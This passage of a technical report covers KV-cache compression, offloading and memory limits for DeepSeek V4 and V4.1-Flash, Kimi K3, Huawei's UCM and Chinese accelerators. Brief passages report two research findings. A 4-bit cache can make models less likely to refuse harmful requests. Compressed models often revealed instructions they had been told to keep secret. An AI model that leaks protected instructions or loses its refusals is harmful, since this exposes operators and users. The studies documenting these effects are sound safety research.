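Combining compression methods multiplies the savings. Storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the cache to a quarter of its size, as would merging every four tokens into one, so doing both would shrink it to a sixteenth. The combined loss in accuracy is harder to predict.

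### Merged tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V3.2, the model before V4, added sparse attention to MLA. A small scoring component called an indexer selected which earlier tokens each new token would attend to. V4 applies the same idea to a cache in which several tokens share an entry. It comes in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Most layers in both models alternate between two types of attention.

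Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every four tokens. For each token, the model computes two vectors of 512 numbers, a and b, and a set of weights for each. It then builds one cache entry per block of four tokens from eight vectors, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes:

entry = Σ (this block) w_a ⊙ a + Σ (previous block) w_b ⊙ b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors number by number. The eight weights for each of the 512 positions add up to one. Each token contributes to two entries, through a in its own block and through b in the next.

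The layer also stores a shorter key of 128 numbers with each entry for the indexer to use. When the model processes a new token, it computes 64 indexer queries, q_h, and gives every earlier entry a score:

score = Σ_h w_h × max(0, q_h · k)

where k is the entry's indexer key and w_h is the weight of each query. The model runs attention only on the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. All heads share these entries, and each entry serves as both key and value.

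A token cannot read the entry for its own block, because that entry could include later tokens. Each layer therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. One million tokens produce about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. It also keeps a sliding window.

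The size of the cache follows from these settings. V4 stores 64 of an entry's 512 numbers in 16 bits each and the rest in 8 bits each, 576 bytes in total. An indexer key uses 4 bits per number and takes up 64 bytes. A CSA layer therefore needs (576 + 64) ÷ 4 = 160 bytes per token, and an HCA layer needs 576 ÷ 128 = 4.5 bytes. V4-Pro has about 30 layers of each type, so its cache grows by roughly 5,000 bytes per token and reaches about 5 GB at one million tokens, not counting the sliding windows.

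*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, V4-Pro's KV cache is 10% the size of V3.2's, and V4-Flash's is 7%. If V4-Pro needs 5 GB, V3.2 would need about 50 GB. That is less than the 70 GB V3 needs with a 16-bit cache, so the V3.2 cache in this comparison seems to be stored mostly in 8 bits. V4-Pro's cache is about 7% the size of V3's.

The model reads only a small part of this cache at each decode step. With one million tokens, a CSA layer stores 160 MB. Its indexer reads 250,000 keys, or 16 MB, and attention then reads about 0.6 MB of selected entries. Across the whole model, a step reads around 640 MB of the 5 GB, mostly indexer keys.

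### Shared caches in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash into service in September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, almost twice as many as V4-Flash, but needs about a quarter as much cache per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) attributes the reduction to sharing caches between layers and storing them at 4-bit precision.

The first two of the model's 40 layers use only a sliding window. The next 18 form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer builds a cache with one entry for every two tokens and selects 512 entries to read. The other five layers reuse the cache and the selection, but each computes its own queries and keeps its own sliding window.

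The last 20 layers share a single cache, which has one entry per token. The first of these layers scores every entry and shortlists up to 16,384 of them. Four later layers make new selections from this shortlist, and the remaining layers reuse the latest selection. Since the model computes this cache from the output of layer 20, it can skip nearly all the work of the last 20 layers during prefill. It uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

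As a result, 38 layers need only four caches between them. Three hold half an entry per token and one holds a full entry, for a total of 2.5. Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which comes to 288 bytes. The indexer key takes another 68 bytes:

(3 × ½ + 1) entries × (288 + 68) bytes = 890 bytes per token.

The table compares the DeepSeek models. The figures for V4 are estimates based on its layer settings.

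| Model | Entries per token, all layers | Cache per token | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 61 | 70,272 bytes | 70 GB |
| V4-Pro | about 8 | about 5,000 bytes | 5 GB |
| V4-Flash | about 5 | about 3,500 bytes | 3.5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 2.5 | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB |

V4.1-Flash's KV cache is 79 times smaller than V3's. It has 24 times fewer entries and 3.2 times fewer bytes per entry, so merging and sharing account for much more of the reduction than lower precision does.

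V3's figure covers its entire cache, in 16-bit numbers, while the 890 bytes cover only the part that grows with the text, which DeepSeek calls the global cache. They leave out the sliding windows, which hold 128 tokens in each of 40 layers and take up at least 2.6 MB per text at 8 bits. That is negligible for a million tokens, but in texts shorter than about 3,000 tokens the windows take up more memory than the global cache. At 1,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash needs about 3.5 MB and V3 needs 20 times as much, 70 MB. The 890 bytes also exclude copies that DeepSeek keeps on drives or in host memory for later requests.

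With caches this small, the weights become the main use of memory. Even at 4 bits each, 552 billion parameters take up 276 GB, as much as the global caches of 310 texts of a million tokens each.

Each decode step also reads less data. At one million tokens, it reads roughly 180 MB of the 890 MB global cache, again mostly indexer keys. According to DeepSeek, lengthening the context from 4,000 to one million tokens increases the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

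Other labs have built similar savings into their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses MLA in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 summarize earlier text in a fixed-size recurrent state. The model's KV cache would therefore need about 28 GB for one million tokens at 16-bit precision. An earlier design called YOCO lets the upper half of a model's layers share a cache produced by the lower half. DeepSeek based part of V4.1-Flash on this design. In HySparse, sparse-attention layers reuse the caches of full-attention layers.

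### How well the compressed models handle long texts

A model trained with a compressed cache can learn to compensate for the missing detail. V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion training tokens and then switched to sparse attention, while V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start. DeepSeek added 4-bit storage only in the last phase of training, through quantization-aware training, in which the model calculates with rounded values so that its weights adapt to the errors.

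DeepSeek describes the resulting loss in accuracy as marginal, but it kept the sliding windows in 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. Its benchmark scores give only indirect evidence about the cost of compression. LongBench-V2 asks questions about long documents, and DeepSeek ran it on each model before the final phase of training:

| Model | Parameters | LongBench-V2 score |
|---|---|---|
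| V3.2 | 671 billion | 40.2 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 44.7 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 45.2 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 51.5 |

All three newer models beat V3.2 with much smaller caches, so heavy compression doesn't rule out better results. But DeepSeek also improved the training data and other parts of the design, and those changes could hide a loss in quality from compression.

V4.1-Flash's results are harder to interpret. It slightly outscores V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 74.1 to 73.5, but trails it by six points on LongBench-V2, possibly because its cache is smaller. Model size could also explain the gap, since V4-Pro is about three times as large and has an even bigger lead on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall that does not depend on long texts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models of the same size, trained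 on the same data, with and without compression.

*DeepSeek-V4* also reports tests at one million tokens. On MRCR, which measures retrieval from a long context, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On CorpusQA, which is closer to real use, V4-Pro scored 62.0, Gemini 53.8 and Claude 71.7. V4's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined.

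### Storing fewer bits in a finished model

Without further training, a developer has to choose a rounding method that does little damage. The simplest divides the range of a group of numbers into equal steps:

step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

Two bits allow only four levels, so one unusually large number makes the steps between them too coarse for the other numbers in its group. Large numbers in keys tend to occur at the same positions in every token's vector, while those in values tend to occur in particular tokens. A method called KIVI therefore groups keys by position and values by token, and it leaves the most recent tokens in 16 bits.

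*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compares KIVI with three other methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. TurboQuant applies a random rotation to each vector to spread out the large numbers, then rounds it. SnapKV evicts tokens, and CaM merges evicted tokens into ones it keeps. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the four question-answering scores averaged. Some of the compression figures come from other tests of the same kind.

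| Method | Compression | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 1 | 49.9 | 27.2 |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 3.2 | 50.7 | 27.0 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 5.3 | 49.1 | 27.0 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 3.8 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | 4.3 | 48.2 | 16.4 |
| SnapKV | 4.0 | 52.8 | 23.0 |
| CaM | 1.0–1.3 for questions, 3.1–13.8 for summaries | 53.7 | 17.6 |

Only KIVI stayed within one point of the full cache on both tasks. Its 2-bit version compressed the cache by a factor of 5.3 instead of 8 because it also stores a minimum and step size for each group of 32 numbers, which adds about one bit per number.

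Some of the other results may have causes besides compression. CaM scored 3.8 points higher than the full cache on question answering, but it had hardly compressed the cache, because it compresses only while the model generates text and the answers were short. Agrawal and Mayer ran CaM and SnapKV in different software from the full-cache baseline, which could explain part of the apparent gains of both methods. TurboQuant's low summarization scores come from a single run, and using 4 bits instead of 3 did not improve them, so the software may have contributed to those scores too.

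Large models can also lose a lot of accuracy at 4 bits. Ni and colleagues converted the caches of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses MLA, and Kimi K3 to NVIDIA's 4-bit format without further training. R1's average over nine tests fell from 59.8% to 54.1%. Kimi K3 lost more:

| Test | 16-bit | Plain 4-bit | Corrected 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (long-text retrieval) | 97.0% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
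| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.2% | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5% | 10.7% | 57.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.5% | 2.3% | 58.1% |
| Average of all nine tests | 80.3% | 63.8% | 80.3% |

The rounding errors were largest in the 64 numbers of the separate positional key. The corrected version stores those errors as a second set of 4-bit numbers and adds them back. This restored both models' average scores while keeping their caches at about a third of their 16-bit size.

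The experiment also ran the attention arithmetic in 4 bits, so these losses do not come from storage alone. 4-bit arithmetic makes attention faster on chips that support it. V4.1-Flash instead converts its 4-bit cache to a more precise format before calculating, so it gets the smaller cache even on chips that cannot multiply 4-bit numbers.

Kimi K3's results also show that a retrieval test can miss large losses in other skills. It lost one point on RULER while its programming scores collapsed. Simpler tests are even less informative. In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), five models found one fact in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens every time, with every compression method tested. Quantization can also affect behaviour that accuracy tests do not measure. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 4-bit cache can make a model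 less likely to refuse harmful requests. The effect was severe in one model and mild in another.

### Deleting tokens

Eviction methods have to predict which tokens the model will need later. SnapKV scores each earlier token by how much attention it receives from the last few tokens of the prompt, then keeps the highest-scoring tokens and the most recent ones. StreamingLLM uses position alone and keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

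Moderate eviction often lowers scores by a few points. *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning* (2026) tested SnapKV with Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning questions about long texts. Keeping 40% of the cache lowered the average score from 54.2% to 51.1% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The loss grew with text length, from 2.5 points at 16,000 tokens to 4.0 at 64,000.

A model's average score can hide the fact that compression has made it ignore one instruction completely. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh et al., 2025) tested five eviction methods on prompts with several instructions, using models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. As compression increased, some instructions lost their effect much sooner than others. In one experiment, the prompt told the models not to reveal their instructions and then gave them a task. With the cache compressed, the models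 usually still did the task well but often revealed the instructions when asked.

This happened partly because the methods deleted more of the instruction that came first. Reversing the order protected the secrecy instruction better but made the models worse at the task. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by evicting a similar share of each instruction, which requires the developer to mark where each one begins and ends.

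Eviction can do more damage when a model reasons at length, because later steps depend on earlier results. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) reports accuracy of 22% when 70% of the cache was kept and zero when 50% was kept. *EpiKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) found that under the strongest existing method, completed answers were wrong about as often as without eviction. Most of the accuracy loss came from answers that looped until they hit the length limit.

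Longer answers also use up some of the memory and time that eviction saves. *SkipKV* (2025) reports that deleting parts of words or results can make a model check its work repeatedly. It also found that accuracy dropped more when the model served several users at once, which is when a provider would benefit most from a smaller cache.

Better guesses about which tokens matter may not solve this. *Random Attention* (2026) concludes that ranking tokens contributes almost nothing in reasoning, except when a rare fact appears only once. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* did find that attention-based ranking had a 4–10% advantage over random deletion, but both failed at the same point.

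Compression can also save less memory than intended. In models with grouped-query attention, several heads share a cache, but many eviction methods choose tokens for each head separately. The software then has to keep every token that any of those heads chose. *Page-EntroKV* (Inbasekaran, 2026) measured this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and six heads per group. With a target of 2% of the cache, the software kept up to 5.1 times as much, or about 10%. Choosing tokens for the whole group avoids the excess.

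Storing unimportant tokens in very few bits is less risky than deleting them. *QEvict* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored within 2.4 points of the full cache on RULER with 32,000 tokens, using a fifth of the usual cache memory. It scored 8.6 points higher than the best method that quantized the whole cache to a similar size.

### Reading less of a full cache

Sparse attention avoids permanent mistakes, because a token the model skips at one step is still available at the next. V4 learns what to select during training, while *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) adds selection to models that are already trained. It divides the cache into 16-token pages and stores a summary of each page's keys: their average and the main directions in which they vary. At each step, it uses these summaries to estimate how much attention each page would receive, then reads only the pages with the highest estimates,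 plus the first and latest pages.

On texts of more than 100,000 tokens, reading 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2% of the cache, gave roughly the same average score as reading everything. Scores depended heavily on which tokens were selected. On a set of 2026 competition mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% with LOCKS and 33.3% with Quest, an older method that read the same number of tokens.

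A model also fails on hard problems if it reads too few tokens. When Hwang allowed only 64 tokens per step, even a model that selected them by their exact attention scores solved none of the competition problems, though it solved 56% of an easier set.

The gain in speed was much smaller than the reduction in tokens read. At a context of 512,000 tokens, a 9-billion-parameter model took 10.1 milliseconds per step with LOCKS and 18.0 with ordinary attention. With LOCKS, the model still had to read its weights and all the page summaries. Those summaries also add 4–10% to the cache, so a 128K-token text that needs 16 GiB with Llama-3.1-8B would need up to 17.6 GiB. This kind of sparse attention can free HBM only if the full cache is stored elsewhere.

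## What can be moved out of high-bandwidth memory?

A server with accelerators also has ordinary DRAM, called host memory, and usually solid-state drives (SSDs). Both have far more space than HBM, and the US export-control entry for HBM covers neither. Offloading means keeping data in host memory or on SSDs and fetching it when the accelerator needs it. This works well for data that the accelerator uses rarely or can request in advance, but badly for data it has to reread for every token.

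### Memory tiers and the transfer condition

*Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) tested offloading on servers with NVIDIA's H200. The table gives the approximate size and speed of each kind of memory in such a server, with a typical range for SSD speeds. The last column shows the minimum time to read 70 GB, the size of DeepSeek-V3's KV cache for one million tokens.

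| Location | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM of one H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 0.015 s |
| Host memory, over a PCIe 5 link | about 2 TB per server | 64 GB/s | 1.1 s |
| Another server's memory, over a 400-gigabit network | about 2 TB per server | 50 GB/s | 1.4 s |
| One SSD | 3.5 TB | 7–14 GB/s | 5–10 s |

PCIe is the standard connection between an accelerator and its host. Offloading causes no delay if

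bytes to move ÷ bandwidth of the link ≤ time between requesting the data and needing it,

and if the accelerator has other work to do in the meantime.

The 70 GB cache fails this test during decode. The accelerator would have to fetch the whole cache over the PCIe link for every token, which would limit it to less than one token per second. In a 30-millisecond decode step, the link can deliver only about 1.9 GB, while the H200 can read nearly its entire HBM.

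Loading the same cache once, before decode begins, is much faster than recomputing it. The transfer takes 1.1 seconds. Recomputing the cache would take an H100 about three minutes at 40% of its peak speed, counting only the multiplications with V3's weights, and attention over such a long text would add much more.

### Optimizer values

Training uses the optimizer's values only once per step, after it has computed the gradients, so those values can be stored elsewhere for the rest of the step. Microsoft's ZeRO-Offload (2021), an extension of the ZeRO sharding method, keeps Adam's two averages and the 32-bit copy of the weights in host memory. The accelerator sends its gradients to the host, where the server's ordinary processor runs Adam and returns the updated 16-bit weights. The method transfers 2 bytes per parameter in each direction and frees at least 12 of the 16 bytes that each parameter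 takes up in HBM. Huang and Liu note that its successor, ZeRO-Infinity, moves training values to SSDs as well as host memory.

The PCIe link is rarely the obstacle. In Zhang and Su's set-up for DeepSeek-V3, the accelerators with the most parameters handle 6.25 billion each. Sending the gradients to the host and the weights back would take about 0.2 seconds each way, while China Telecom's training steps, for example, lasted about 27 seconds. Updating the weights on the host would take longer, because it has to read and write about 28 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 TB for eight such accelerators. A server with 16 DDR5 modules would need about 1.7 seconds to do this.

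Those eight accelerators would also need 600 GB of host memory for the offloaded values. Large clusters can avoid most of this offloading by first sharding the values across copies of the model. With eight copies, each accelerator has only about 9 GB left to offload. Optimizer offloading is therefore most useful to a lab that wants to train or fine-tune a model on a few accelerators. In larger runs, activations may be the better candidate for offloading, and Zhipu moves some of them to host memory.

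### KV caches kept between requests

Many requests to an AI service begin with text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or a long document. If the provider has kept the KV cache for that text, it can load the cache and run prefill only on the new part. The new request must match the cached text from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

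Moonshot AI built its Kimi service around this idea. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service combines the spare host memory and SSDs of its servers into one shared cache store. The software divides each text into blocks of 512 tokens and labels each block with a code computed from its contents and all the preceding blocks. When a request arrives, a scheduler looks for the longest matching series of stored blocks and picks a server for prefill. That server loads the stored cache one layer at a time while it computes, then streams the new cache to another server for decode.

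A larger store can supply more of the blocks that requests need. Qin and colleagues sampled 23,608 requests from an hour of Kimi's traffic, with an average of 8,590 input tokens and 182 output tokens. A store of 1,000 blocks would have supplied 34% of the blocks needed, and one of 50,000 blocks would have supplied 55%. Going beyond 50,000 blocks hardly helped with this sample, although the full service would need a proportionally larger store.

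Those 50,000 blocks cover 25.6 million tokens. The caches would take up 8.4 TB for a model of Llama 2 70B's design, which Qin and colleagues used in their tests. They would take up 1.8 TB for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 GB for V4.1-Flash. Compression thus reduces the storage needed for offloading and shortens every transfer by the same factor.

In tests that replayed real traffic, Mooncake handled 75% more requests than the system Qin and colleagues compared it with. Some of that gain may come from running prefill and decode on separate servers, which Mooncake also does.

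DeepSeek began storing caches on disk for all its customers in August 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that for a 128K-token prompt consisting mostly of repeated text, the wait for the first token fell from 13 seconds to half a second. It credited multi-head latent attention with making the caches small enough for cheap disks. The arithmetic supports this. At V3's cache size, 128K tokens take up 9 GB, which a few SSDs together can deliver in half a second. Ordinary multi-head attention would need 524 GB, and loading that in half a second would require more than 1 TB per second of bandwidth.

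DeepSeek's prices also suggest that reusing cached input saves a lot of computation. In 2024 it charged a tenth as much for cached input as for new input. In September 2026, V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices per million tokens were $0.003 for cached input and $0.15 for new input, a 50-fold difference, according to *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*.

### Huawei's Unified Cache Manager

Huawei launched similar software, the Unified Cache Manager (UCM), in August 2025. The company said UCM could reduce China's dependence on HBM, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei unveils AI software to boost inference*. UCM keeps the caches in active use in HBM, recently used ones in each server's host memory, and the rest in shared storage. It runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and on chips from NVIDIA and the Chinese designers Moore Threads and MetaX, according to the *UCM Store Deployment Guide* from vLLM,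 a widely used open-source program for running language models.

UCM's designers chose a central store over separate ones for each server. Separate stores may hold several copies of the same cache, and a scheduler has to track which server has what. A central store lets any server handle any request, though the cache may take slightly longer to arrive. UCM's *Prefix Cache* argues that SSDs suit this purpose because the software mostly reads large blocks, which depends more on bandwidth than on quick access.

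According to the deployment guide, UCM makes responses 3 to 10 times faster in uses such as long conversations. The gain depends on how much of each prompt is already in storage, so a service with few repeated prompts would gain much less. The guide's demonstration runs the same benchmark twice, which lets UCM reuse the first run's caches in the second.

Even when UCM works well, it mainly saves prefill computation. It also frees the HBM that would otherwise hold the caches of users who have stopped typing or are waiting for a program to finish. But when a user returns, the cache has to go back into HBM before ordinary decode can start. UCM therefore doesn't reduce the HBM needed per active user, unless the provider also uses one of UCM's sparse-attention options.

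Sparse attention could in principle also leave most of an active cache in host memory. V4.1-Flash makes eight selections of 512 entries for each new token, and each entry takes up 288 bytes. For 128 users, that is about 150 MB per step, which would take 2.4 milliseconds to transfer over one PCIe link. The accelerator would still need the indexer keys in HBM, but these make up only a fifth of the cache. However, the model selects entries immediately before it uses them, so the accelerator would have to wait for them to arrive. The transfer would probably also take longer than 2.4 milliseconds because it involves many small entries. DeepSeek keeps the whole global cache in HBM while a request is running.

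### Bounded replay in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Once DeepSeek had compressed the main part of its caches, the uncompressed sliding windows became a storage problem. Every layer of V4 keeps separate entries for the last 128 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, storing these entries for every position in a text would take about eight times as much space as storing the compressed ones. Almost all of that space would be wasted, because a later request needs only the 128 entries just before the point where it continues the text.

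DeepSeek therefore stored the windows at only two points per request, the end of the prompt and the end of the answer. Even so, they filled nearly half of its long-term cache. It could have stored none and recomputed them, but exact recomputation is expensive. An entry in the top layer depends on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, each of which depends on 128 tokens in the layer below that, and so on. The number of tokens to process again is

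tokens to replay = layers × window length,

or 43 × 128 = 5,504 for V4-Flash. A user who sends a one-line reply would trigger thousands of tokens of extra work.

Bounded replay processes only the last 128 tokens, however many layers the model has. The first of these tokens would normally attend to earlier tokens, but the software cuts off the window at the start of the replay. The recomputed entries are therefore approximate and vary slightly with where the replay begins. DeepSeek says the effect on answer quality is negligible.

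V4.1-Flash uses replay differently in the two halves of the network. For the first 20 layers, DeepSeek keeps recent windows for a few minutes in a pool that takes up 10% of each server's host memory, and replays tokens only if the windows have expired. The pool covers most conversations in progress. For the last 20 layers, it replays the final 128 tokens of every prompt, which lets the model skip those layers for the rest of the prompt. DeepSeek simulated this shortcut during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt.

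The long-term cache now contains only the global entries, which DeepSeek keeps for at least 72 hours. Leaving out the windows cuts the cache roughly in half, and the global entries are a quarter of their former size, so the cache is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's. At 890 bytes per token, one 3.5 TB SSD could hold the caches of about 3,900 texts of a million tokens each, compared with 50 for V3.

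### Rarely used experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to offloading, since each token uses only a few experts. Each layer of V4.1-Flash has one expert that every token uses and 384 others. Each token activates six of the 384, so a step for a single user needs less than 2% of them.

But providers serve many users at once. If 128 users each need six experts and the model spreads its choices evenly, each decode step uses about 87% of the experts in every layer. Huang and Liu put V4.1-Flash's weights, excluding its lookup tables, at 307 GB. Reading those weights over the PCIe links of four H200s would take about 1.2 seconds per step, but the measured decode steps took 11 to 43 milliseconds.

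With one user, the experts for each token would total about 4.8 GB and take 75 milliseconds to move over one link. That is slow but usable on a personal machine, especially if the most frequently used experts stay in the accelerator's memory. A layer normally chooses its experts just before it runs them, leaving little time to load them. Researchers have tried to predict the choice from past use, and a design called Pre-gated MoE makes the model choose one layer early. Systems that stream weights from storage therefore mostly serve single users or process large batches offline.

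### Engram's lookup tables

DeepSeek designed Engram, a type of lookup table inside the model, so that the accelerator can determine early which data it needs. Ordinary models use several layers of computation to recognise fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great". Engram instead looks up stored information about short sequences of tokens, which leaves those layers free for other work.

V4.1-Flash has two of these tables, in layers 1 and 14, counting from zero. For every token, the model takes the sequences of two, three and four tokens ending with that token. Eight hash functions each convert every sequence into a row number, so the model fetches 24 rows from each table. It then scales the retrieved information according to how well it fits the context and adds it to the token's vector. The tables contain 196 billion parameters and take up 203 GB, but a decode step for 128 users reads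 only about 0.8 MB from each table.

The row numbers depend only on the text, not on anything the model computes, so the software can request every row at the start of a step, while the accelerator works on earlier layers.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the January 2026 paper that introduced Engram, DeepSeek tested whether tables are a good use of parameters. It replaced some of the experts in a 26.7-billion-parameter model with a table of 5.7 billion parameters, keeping the total size and training data the same. Scores rose from 57.4 to 60.4 on the MMLU knowledge test and from 50.9 to 55.9 on the BBH reasoning test. With the table switched off, the model kept only 29% of its performance on trivia questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension, so the table appears to store mainly facts. In a separate test, adding a 100-billion-parameter table in host memory slowed a model on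 an H800 by at most 2.8%.

DeepSeek keeps V4.1-Flash's tables in different places for different tasks. When it serves the model, it keeps them in host memory. During training, it divides their rows among the accelerators and collects the rows for a whole batch in advance. It also replaced Adam with an optimizer that keeps one value per table parameter instead of two, which saves about 0.8 TB if each value takes 4 bytes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. During generation, DeepSeek keeps the tables in the accelerators' own memory, because host memory is already under pressure and can become too fragmented.

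Huang and Liu tested whether a provider could move the tables to even cheaper storage. They deliberately delayed the data to find when the accelerators began to wait. Layer 14 needs its rows about 9.3 milliseconds after the start of a step, but layer 1 needs them after only 0.3 milliseconds. Reading the rows from an SSD takes 2 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for layer 14 but too slow for layer 1. The table shows how the location of the two tables affected decode with 128 users.

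| Location of the tables | Host memory used | Step time, coding agents | Step time, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in host memory | 223 GiB | 29.4 ms | 33.7 ms |
| Layer 1 in host memory, layer 14 on an SSD | about 129 GiB | no change | −0.1% |
| Both on one SSD | 34 GiB | +6.4% | +7.2% |
| Both on four SSDs, with frequently used rows in HBM | 34 GiB | +0.7% | +1.7% |

The last arrangement used about 1 GB of HBM across four accelerators. Keeping both tables in another server's memory caused no measurable slowdown at 128 users, because those reads took only about 0.2 milliseconds.

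### More capacity, but no more bandwidth

Four H200s have 564 GB of HBM in total. Storing V4.1-Flash's weights and both tables there would leave only 54 GB for KV caches and working space. Offloading the tables increases that to 257 GB.

Offloading barely reduces the memory bandwidth needed. The tables accounted for less than 2 MB of reading per step, so moving them leaves nearly all the HBM traffic in place. The weights and active caches that slow decode must stay in HBM.

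The method also shifts part of the shortage to host memory. Huang and Liu ran 256 coding agents with little HBM available for caches. Moving the Engram tables to SSDs freed 189 GiB of host memory, and using 185 GiB of it for KV caches raised output by 36%. With the tables still in host memory, the same result took 408 GiB. When they doubled the HBM available for caches, the additional host memory made no difference.

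Host memory had become expensive by late 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per unit had therefore risen about 4.5-fold. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. SSDs are much cheaper per byte, but their prices were rising too. TrendForce forecast fourth-quarter price increases of 10–15% for conventional DRAM contracts and 15–20% for the flash memory in SSDs, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

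Software can move some data from HBM to host memory, which uses ordinary DRAM. Chinese companies can buy this DRAM from CXMT, which needs less than a third as much wafer capacity to make a gigabyte of it as to make a gigabyte of HBM.

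## Is capacity or bandwidth the harder limit for Chinese accelerators?

Offloading gives an accelerator more room for data but almost no additional bandwidth, so it helps most when a chip runs out of capacity before bandwidth. Whether that happens varies among Chinese chips and also depends on the model, the number of users and how quickly the provider wants to generate text.

### How the chips compare

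The table gives peak speeds for dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. A chip's ridge point depends on the precision, because the chip processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones while its bandwidth in bytes stays the same.

| Chip | Capacity | Bandwidth | 16-bit speed | 16-bit ridge point | 8-bit speed | 8-bit ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 280 | 175 | – | – |
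| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 781 | 244 | – | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 500 | 313 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 500 | 125 | 1,000 | 250 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 | 37 | 296 | 74 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 990 | 295 | 1,979 | 591 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2,250 | 281 | 4,500 | 563 |

Xu's Huawei keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), gave the 8-bit speed of the 950 series but no 16-bit speed, so the table assumes the 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed. Xu also said that 384 Ascend 910Cs deliver 300,000 trillion operations per second, or 781 trillion each. According to Epoch AI, the 910C cannot calculate directly in the 8-bit floating-point format that the newer chips use. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that the 910C joins two 910Bs in one package,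 so the 910B has half the 910C's memory. The table's speed for the 910B is StepFun's figure for the slowest version.

The two Ascend 950s have the same arithmetic speed because they use the same logic die. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of the B300 but less than a quarter of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Relative to arithmetic speed, the 950DT therefore has more than twice as much bandwidth as the B300.

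### A test for a full chip

Suppose that decode reads everything in memory once for each new token. The shortest possible step with a full memory is then

shortest step = capacity ÷ bandwidth.

Bandwidth is the limit if a provider needs a shorter step than this, because it has to leave part of the memory empty. If it can accept a longer step, the memory fills up first and capacity is the limit. The table shows how much memory each chip can use at two speeds. It includes a 96 GB version of the 950DT, which has the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version.

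| Chip | Shortest step with full memory | Usable at 50 ms per token | Usable at 20 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 40 ms | all 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Ascend 950PR | 80 ms | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB | 36 ms | all 144 GB | 80 GB |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 24 ms | all 96 GB | 80 GB |
| H20 | 24 ms | all 96 GB | 80 GB |
| H100 | 24 ms | all 80 GB | 67 GB |
| B300 | 36 ms | all 288 GB | 160 GB |

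A target of 50 ms per token gives each user 20 tokens per second. *MiniMax-M2.5*, a guide from SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, uses this target in one of its set-ups for Ascend servers. At 50 ms, bandwidth is the limit only for the 950PR, which cannot use 48 GB of its memory. At 20 ms, bandwidth is the limit for every chip in the table.

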